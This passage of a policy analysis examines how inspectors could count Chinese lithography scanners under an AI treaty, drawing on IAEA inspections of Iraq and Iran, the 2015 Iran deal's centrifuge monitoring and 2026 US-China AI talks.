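After its defeat in the Gulf War, Iraq had to declare its whole nuclear programme and admit inspectors to any site that a UN commission chose. Its April 1991 declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. It left out both separator plants, the centrifuge and weapons sites, and every engineering and manufacturing facility, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

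The first inspection began on 15 May, and inspectors quickly located most of the material they already knew about (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). Iraq had moved its highly enriched fuel during the bombing and buried it in farmland, but its staff readily showed inspectors the pits and helped with the measurements. An inspection limited to declared material would have found a cooperative state with most of that material accounted for.

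The second team searched for equipment, and at Fallujah in late June it photographed lorries carrying separator parts away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Histories of the inspections also credit an Iraqi defector with revealing the programme. Iraq began to admit more in July, and by September inspectors had uncovered both industrial-scale plants. According to an IAEA report to the United Nations, Iraq had scattered several hundred tonnes of nuclear material across the country, and its records were incomplete because it had hidden the material in a hurry.

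The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* states that Iraq's enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. Without the war, Iraq might therefore have had the material for a bomb before anyone had the authority to search Tarmiya.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's near-success persuaded governments to strengthen inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards. The state must then declare more than its nuclear material, including some research and the manufacture of listed equipment such as electromagnetic separators and centrifuge rotor tubes. Inspectors can also visit many more places at short notice and take samples there.

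*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* adds that the Protocol lowers the political barrier to investigating a suspect site, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. It finds no known major failure of this stronger system. That record is encouraging, but it can't include programmes nobody has found. A state that wants a secret programme can also refuse to join or can stop complying.

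Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the Protocol provisionally until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that until Iran applies it again, the agency can't give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### How the 2015 deal counted centrifuges

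A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a chain called a cascade. Iran got its first designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Its most common machine, the IR-1, is based on Pakistan's P-1, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The IR-1's spinning part, the rotor, is reportedly 180 cm long and 10.5 cm wide, with aluminium tubes connected by flexible steel joints called bellows. Once Iran could make these parts itself, foreign sales records no longer showed how many centrifuges it could build.

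In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the EU that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal's *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of every centrifuge rotor tube and bellows in the country and report all changes. Inspectors could number and count these parts, including those inside finished centrifuges. Iran also had to declare every place that made these parts, along with its flow-forming machines (which shape metal tubes), filament-winding machines (which make tubes from fibre) and mandrels (the cores used to form the tubes). The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously with cameras and seals.

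The deal also limited production. Iran could make new IR-1s only when its stock of spares fell to 500, and only as fast as old machines failed. From the end of the eighth year, it could make two advanced models, up to 200 of each per year, but without rotors until the end of the tenth year. A centrifuge can't enrich uranium without its rotor, so Iran could keep its factories working without adding usable machines.

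The negotiators also covered the kind of gap that Iraq had exploited. For ten years Iran could use no enrichment method except gas centrifuges, and the text names electromagnetic separation among the methods it ruled out. The main commitments had different time limits, most of them counted from January 2016:

| Commitment | Years |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes, bellows and the equipment that makes them | 20 |
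| Enrichment only at Natanz, and to no more than 3.67% | 15 |
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 |
| No enrichment method other than centrifuges | 10 |

If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran to respond. It could then request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter. If the two sides hadn't agreed within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China together couldn't block a decision. The MIRI draft's challenge inspections would start within 24 hours of approval, but China could veto them.

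The 24-day limit worked better for catching some violations than others. Traces of uranium are hard to remove completely in that time. But a workshop can make rotors without having any uranium on site, and its owner could move the machines out within days.

### What Iran's withdrawal cost the inspectors

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began reducing its compliance a year later and stopped implementing the deal altogether on 23 February 2021. At first it let the IAEA's cameras keep running but stored the recordings in Iran under seal, so that if the deal was revived, inspectors could reconstruct what had happened.

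That plan had already begun to fail by June 2021, when an apparent attack damaged the centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Business Recorder reported that one of four IAEA cameras had been destroyed and that Iran did not hand over its storage device. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA's June 2022 report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* says it isn't certain that the workshop made nothing in the meantime. Production soon moved to Esfahan. Inspectors sealed the machines at Karaj on 22 January 2022 and set up cameras in the new workshop two days later (IAEA, 2022).

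In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras the agency had installed for the deal. The IAEA's Director General said the count might still be recoverable if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. More than 12 weeks had passed when the IAEA issued its September 2022 report. In it, the agency warned that confirming the number of centrifuges would remain a considerable challenge even with all of Iran's records, extra inspections and complete camera data. By its September 2025 report, the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made.

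The arithmetic shows why time makes the problem worse:

$$\text{machines now} = \text{machines at the last count} + \text{made since} - \text{broken since}$$

Suppose Iran could make 100 centrifuges a month (an invented figure). After 12 weeks without cameras, it could have up to about 280 uncounted centrifuges, and after three years up to 3,600. Putting the cameras back would stop the uncertainty from growing but wouldn't reduce it. Iran could also report working machines as broken. The deal had guarded against this by having inspectors confirm each failure before Iran removed the machine.

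Inspectors could still see the centrifuges installed at declared plants, which numbered more than 20,000 before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They couldn't tell how many others were in storage or at an undeclared plant. The bombing damaged several centrifuge workshops, but the total remained uncertain because nobody outside Iran knew how many machines had been elsewhere.

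The IAEA knew far more about the uranium. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which it had verified all but 8 kg. This was partly because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered enriched uranium and remained in force, whereas the monitoring of rotors depended on the 2015 deal. The agency says it also can't restore its knowledge of Iran's heavy water or uranium ore concentrate, which only the deal covered.

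Since the bombing, inspectors have lost track of the enriched uranium too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November 2026 Iran had let them visit only the Bushehr power plant, and that the IAEA's board had referred the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA has never inspected one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

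### What carries over to chip tools

Counting Chinese lithography scanners is most like counting Iranian centrifuge rotors. Foreign sales records are no use in either case, so inspectors have to start from a complete inventory and watch the factory. They also need to identify a part that every machine requires and few workshops can make. For a scanner, the projection lens is an obvious candidate.

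Scanners should be much easier to count than centrifuges. Aishengna plans to make about 25 in its first two years, and each is far larger than a centrifuge rotor, which two people could carry. If inspectors lost access for seven months while the company was making 20 a year, they would miss at most 12 scanners. But one missing scanner matters far more than one missing centrifuge. At the middle-case values, those 12 could supply about 1.3 million H100-equivalents a year.

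Iraq used a process that other countries considered obsolete, because it could build the equipment itself. An AI agreement that named only EUV scanners would repeat the mistake in the old nuclear control lists, because a state could make secret chips with older immersion scanners.

### What does not carry over

Enrichment plants release tiny particles of uranium that inspectors can collect with a swab, and a laboratory can measure how enriched each particle is. Samples taken in Iran in April 2021 showed enrichment up to 63%, above the 60% that Iran had declared. In 1991, samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha, Iraq, contained 93% enriched uranium with a different isotopic makeup from French uranium. Swabs from a chip fab would pick up silicon, metals and traces of photoresist, but this residue would be much the same whether the fab made AI chips or chips for cars.

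Cutting open a finished chip would reveal more, but a secret fab wouldn't sell its chips to the public. Inspectors might be able to examine a discarded wafer instead, if they reached the site before the operator cleared it.

Uranium is unusually easy to track because it is fairly rare and radioactive, while silicon is common and not radioactive. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 g, so the low-case domestic line, at 600 wafers a month, would use less than a tonne of silicon a year. A large solar-panel factory can use more than that in a day. Two wafers, which would yield enough chips to reach the MIRI draft's hardware limit, weigh about a quarter of a kilogram. Inspectors could count polished wafers instead of tracking raw silicon, but ordinary fabs buy the same wafers by the million.

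Enriched uranium has civilian uses, but a single measurement shows how close it is to weapons grade. The Iran deal could confine all of the country's enrichment to one site because its civilian needs were small. China has many fabs that supply phones, cars and household appliances, and no agreement could close all but one. The same production line can make phone processors one week and AI chips the next. An inspector could often tell them apart on a finished wafer because AI chips have larger dies.

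To look at wafers, an inspector has to enter the part of the fab where the owner most wants to protect trade secrets. Iran had secrets too, and the 2015 deal asked the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and technical information. It also let Iran generally limit inspectors to nationals of countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. But Iran wasn't competing to sell centrifuges, whereas chipmakers compete on the settings of their machines, and the people best able to judge whether a 28 nm line is secretly making 7 nm chips have mostly worked for rival companies.

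*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* is fairly optimistic that secrecy can be overcome. It notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But it mainly covers checks on AI chips in data centres, where special hardware might confirm compliance without revealing the owner's data. In a fab, the process settings that inspectors would want to check are often what the owner wants to keep secret.

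China would have more bargaining power than Iraq or Iran had. Iraq admitted inspectors because it had lost a war, and Iran did so in return for relief from sanctions. China would join an AI agreement as an equal of the United States and could end inspections as Iran did. The 2015 deal with Iran promised 20 years of centrifuge rotor monitoring, but inspectors had full access for only about five. Cost wasn't the reason they lost access, since the IAEA put all its monitoring under the deal, including the Additional Protocol, at €10.4 million a year in 2025.

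The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to this part of the problem. Each side let the other inspect its bases, so either would have lost its own access by ending inspections. China might likewise accept inspectors in its fabs and toolmakers if its own inspectors could visit American ones. Under those treaties, however, the two countries mostly counted missiles and other finished weapons, and they got much less practice inspecting each other's factories.

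## Inspecting toolmakers and fabs inside China

If Chinese fabs bought scanners that no foreign company had sold or serviced, inspectors would have to start counting the machines at the factories that build them. A treaty could apply many of the MIRI draft's rules for existing AI chips to scanners. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet. This approach suits scanners well because they are large, and counting them takes little more than access, cameras and seals.

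### Declaring the toolmakers and their suppliers

China would first declare every organisation that assembles immersion or EUV scanners, along with its sites, output and the machines it had already built. The list would include Aishengna, Yuliangsheng, SMEE and the laboratory in Shenzhen. China would also declare the companies and institutes that make the optics, stages and light sources.

These subcontractors would give inspectors a second count to compare with the first. An immersion scanner has one projection lens, which normally stays in the machine for life. If a lens maker had delivered 24 lenses and Aishengna had shipped 20 scanners, inspectors should find four lenses in storage. Lasers are less useful for this comparison because their parts wear out, so a fab may order several replacements for one scanner.

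A government could evade both counts by setting up a second lens workshop. The declaration should also cover the machines that polish large lenses and measure their errors, as Iran had to declare the machines that formed its centrifuge rotors. Few organisations can measure such a large lens to within about a nanometre, so the list of measuring equipment would probably be short.

### Counting scanners at final assembly

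Engineers assemble and test a scanner at the factory before packing it into crates. Inspectors would visit once the lens was in the frame. They would record the serial numbers and attach a seal that breaks if anyone removes the lens. A factory could copy a serial number, so they would also use a microscope to photograph the scratches on a small patch of the metal, which are much harder to copy.

A toolmaker building five scanners a year would finish one about every ten weeks. Even at 20 a year, or one every two and a half weeks, a small resident team could see each one. Cameras would record the exits between visits, and inspectors could open any crate big enough to hold a projection lens.

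The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For more than a decade, American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to a rocket-motor plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but had no general right to watch the work inside the plants.

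### Following scanners to declared fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have each country register its larger groups of AI chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The same rules would work for scanners. The register would show which fab held each machine, and inspectors would check the seal when the crates arrived.

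An unreported move would then be a violation in itself, even if the scanner was used only to make chips unrelated to AI. Inspectors could prove such a move far more easily than they could prove that a fab had made AI chips.

### Monitoring what the scanners print

A declared scanner can still make undeclared AI chips. Suppose a fab has eight scanners that make 288,000 exposures a month, and says it makes only 28 nm chips that need 10 immersion exposures per wafer (an invented figure). It should be processing 28,800 wafers a month. If it were instead making only 7 nm chips, at 40 exposures per wafer, it would process 7,200. Inspectors with a sealed exposure counter on each scanner and a count of the wafers leaving the fab would notice the shortfall.

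A small diversion would be harder to detect. If the fab used 18,000 of its monthly exposures for AI chips, it could make 450 AI wafers a month alongside 27,000 ordinary ones. The average would rise from 10 exposures per wafer to about 10.5, and the fab could claim that it had repeated some exposures to correct mistakes. At the middle-case yield, those 450 wafers would supply about 4,500 H100-equivalents a month.

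Inspectors would therefore need to inspect some of the wafers as well. If they picked 100 finished wafers at random each month, they would have about an 81% chance of picking at least one of the AI wafers, which they could recognise by its larger dies. This works only if every wafer leaves by a route where inspectors can sample it, so they would also have to check the building for other exits.

### Inspecting undeclared sites

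Four missing lenses, an unexplained photoresist order or an employee's report could each justify inspecting a site that China had not declared. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include such challenge inspections, but the review lists them as a way to check facilities already being monitored.

An operator with a few weeks' warning could probably dismantle and remove a scanner. The building would be harder to disguise, because inspectors could still recognise a fab's vibration-isolated floors, pipes for very pure water and large air-filtering system after the machines had gone. They might then know that China had hidden a fab, but not what the fab had made.

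A yearly quota of visits would avoid the veto that the MIRI draft gives each government. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without negotiating each one, but only at declared sites. A quota that covered undeclared sites would be much harder to agree on.

### Reconciling the count

Inspectors would compare the number of scanners that should exist with the number they could find:

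$$\text{starting inventory} + \text{built} - \text{scrapped} = \text{installed} + \text{in stock}$$

Suppose China declares 30 domestic scanners when the agreement begins but has really built 33 and hidden three. It then reports everything honestly for three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at start of year | 30 | 48 | 66 |
| Built | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Scrapped | 2 | 2 | 4 |
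| **Should exist at end of year** | **48** | **66** | **82** |
| Found installed | 41 | 58 | 75 |
| Found in stock | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| **Found in total** | **48** | **66** | **82** |
| Really exist | 51 | 69 | 85 |

The count balances every year even though it always omits the three hidden scanners. Accurate reporting doesn't correct the error, because each year's calculation starts from the previous year's total. It may even do harm, since three years of matching figures would make other governments more confident in the original declaration. At the middle-case values, the hidden scanners could meanwhile supply about 970,000 H100-equivalents.

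The method is much better at catching later cheating. If a scanner disappeared on its way to a fab in year 2, inspectors would find 65 machines where there should be 66. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for small measurement errors when they weigh uranium, but inspectors can count scanners exactly, so even one missing machine needs an explanation.

Inspectors need evidence from before the agreement to find an error in the starting inventory. Lens makers' delivery records are the obvious place to start. If the records listed 38 lenses and inspectors found only 30 in scanners, three in storage and two rejects, three lenses would be missing. China could falsify these records too, but it would have to falsify the records of the lens maker, the stage maker, the toolmaker and any foreign suppliers consistently.

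### Why it matters when counting starts

Aishengna plans to have built 25 scanners by the end of 2027. Inspectors arriving then could trace them all, and many of the engineers who built the first machine would still work there. If output then doubled every year, which nobody has forecast, the total would reach 305 by the end of 2030. By then some scanners would have been through several fabs, others would have been dismantled for parts, and the companies might have merged again. If inspectors failed to trace 2% of the machines, they would probably miss at most one of the 25, but about six of the 305. Six scanners could supply roughly 650,000 H100-equivalents a year.

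China could reduce this problem without admitting any inspectors. Each year, its toolmakers could list the serial numbers of the scanners they had built and publish a hash of the list, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone edited it. The hash would reveal nothing about the machines. If the two countries later signed an agreement, China could hand over the lists, and inspectors could check them against the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them. The lists might be incomplete from the start, but a toolmaker has less reason to leave out machines years before anyone negotiates a limit.

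The imported machines are an easier problem, because foreign sales records provide a starting inventory.

### Trade secrets and managed access

The MIRI draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. Chinese fabs already accept some of this risk by hosting staff from ASML and Tokyo Electron, who probably see more than a treaty inspector would need to. But the fabs chose these suppliers and get working machines in return. A Chinese toolmaker would get nothing comparable for admitting an inspector who had once worked for ASML.

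The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty during an inspection, an arrangement called managed access. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It may also limit a chemical test to showing whether banned substances are present, and limit inspectors to a share of the rooms, which they pick at random. Managed access should work well in a toolmaker's factory, because inspectors can count lenses without seeing their design.

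A fab is harder to inspect because the number and order of exposures are part of its secret recipe. The exposure counter could compare its count with the declaration and show only whether they matched. Neither side would trust a counter that the other had built alone, so they could build ten identical ones together, install one chosen at random and let each side take apart some of the others. Small diversions could still be missed, because an average can hide them.

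No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a host that was hiding something.

China may worry more about revealing the list of suppliers than about revealing its lens designs. American officials could use the list to decide which companies to sanction and which foreign parts to block, and the MATCH Act would give them wide powers to do so. Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard told the Los Angeles Times (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026) that she doubted China would enter a discussion that jeopardised its supply networks. The treaty body could keep the list from national governments, but China would have to believe the list wouldn't leak. An American promise not to restrict declared companies while the agreement lasted would be a stronger safeguard, but US officials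 currently say export controls aren't negotiable.

### Reciprocal visits

China would probably demand equal access to foreign toolmakers, and no American company makes immersion or EUV scanners. An agreement between only the United States and China couldn't give inspectors access to the factories of ASML, Zeiss or Nikon, so the Dutch, German and Japanese governments would have to join.

The United States could offer visits to its own fabs and to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Congress could require these companies to cooperate. As a precedent, the MIRI draft cites a 1998 law that made private companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Visits to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan would be harder to arrange, because Taiwan's government would be unlikely to admit Chinese officials. Both governments might accept staff from third countries.

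If either side refused all visits, the other would have little reason to keep allowing them. The two sides could begin with an equal number of visits instead of insisting on identical sites.

### Military fabs

Neither government is likely to let foreigners into a fab that makes chips for missiles or radar. Many military chips use older processes, so one solution is to let governments bar inspectors only from fabs that have no immersion scanners. Inspectors could still watch deliveries at the gates of those fabs.

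If a military fab needed immersion scanners, the agreement could let it have a fixed number and assume they were used only to make AI chips. Two scanners at the middle-case values could supply 216,000 H100-equivalents a year. That might be tolerable under an agreement that allowed some growth in AI computing power, but it would be far too much under one with limits as low as the MIRI draft's. Monitoring at memory and packaging plants would then have to show that the military fab wasn't making AI chips, but China could claim that those plants were military too.

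### Rebuilt scanners

A fab could build one working scanner from the parts of two broken ones, report both as scrapped, and keep the working machine. The MIRI draft's rules for AI chips suggest a solution. They treat a broken chip as functional until it is destroyed under supervision, and they ban salvaging parts without permission. For scanners, the part to destroy would be the projection lens, because it is the hardest to replace and the fab could keep most of the other parts for repairs.

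Upgrades create a different loophole because they raise output without changing the number of scanners. If a toolmaker sped up 20 scanners from 100 wafers an hour to 175, it would add as much capacity as 15 more scanners running at the old speed. The register should therefore include each scanner's measured speed and overlay, and inspectors should measure both again after a major rebuild. Toolmakers would dislike disclosing overlay because their customers and rivals want to know it.

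### Withdrawal with a working industry in place

Inspection shows how many scanners China has but doesn't remove any. If China withdrew after ten years, it would keep its factories, engineers and machines, and foreign governments could no longer stop production by withholding parts. Critics could reasonably say that the agreement had only given the industry time to grow.

Limiting the number of scanners, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited centrifuges, would reduce how many chips China could make after withdrawing from a treaty. If the other side needed six months to respond, China could make 5.4 million H100-equivalents in that time with 100 domestic scanners at the middle-case values, compared with 1.35 million with 25. Storing surplus scanners without their lenses would slow China further, because engineers would have to refit and realign each machine before using it.

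The last count would also be of some use after inspectors left, because other governments would know how many machines China had on that date and roughly how fast it could build more. A withdrawal would still do harm, and a government that believed China was likely to leave early might prefer to keep its export controls and have no agreement.

### Suppliers, inspectors or both

| | Supplier-based verification | Territorial inspection | Both |
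|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Imported scanners and traceable foreign parts | All declared scanners, and undeclared ones if inspectors learn where to look | All declared scanners, with an independent starting count for imports |
| Intrusiveness | Low, since companies share records they already have | High, since inspectors enter toolmakers and fabs | High at toolmakers, possibly lower at fabs with only imported scanners |
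| Dependence on China's consent | Low for sales records, higher for servicing | Complete | Partial, since old sales records would survive a withdrawal |

The combination is clearly best while China uses both imported and domestic scanners, which it probably will for many years. Sales records for imported scanners can be used to test China's honesty in a way that domestic records can't. If China's declaration left out ten scanners that ASML had shipped, other governments would have good reason to doubt its figure for Aishengna's machines. As the imported scanners wear out, this check will apply to a shrinking share of China's scanners, and inspectors will depend more on what China lets them see.

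The number of sites needn't be a problem. According to the MIRI draft, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production plants. China's scanner makers, their main subcontractors and its advanced fabs would probably number in the dozens. Including every fab that could hide a 7 nm line would raise that number.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

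The reported agenda for AI talks between the American and Chinese governments doesn't include inspections of fabs or toolmakers, so their likely positions have to be inferred from what they say about related subjects. Neither government sounds close to accepting inspectors. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but it requires American officials to get permission before they check how a Chinese buyer uses a controlled tool.

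China and the US held their first AI discussion during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover, or what information the two countries would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

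China's foreign ministry called the AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway" and described its principles as respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Reciprocity would make one-sided inspections of Chinese toolmakers very hard to negotiate.

In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchanges would be voluntary and wouldn't require either government to show the other its factories. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

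Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the meeting. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its chip controls again, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

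Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results from September may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. Other experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* don't expect talks on comprehensive AI governance either. Inspecting toolmakers would go much further than anything now under discussion.

The incident channel could still put in place some of what inspections would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He said the channel would last only if they could protect sensitive information. Officials who had learned to exchange incident reports might later exchange yearly scanner totals, which would reveal little and give future inspectors a starting point.

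The US government may not ask for those totals while they are still easy to check. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind". If the US government believes this, it has little reason to use its bargaining power to count five scanners a year.
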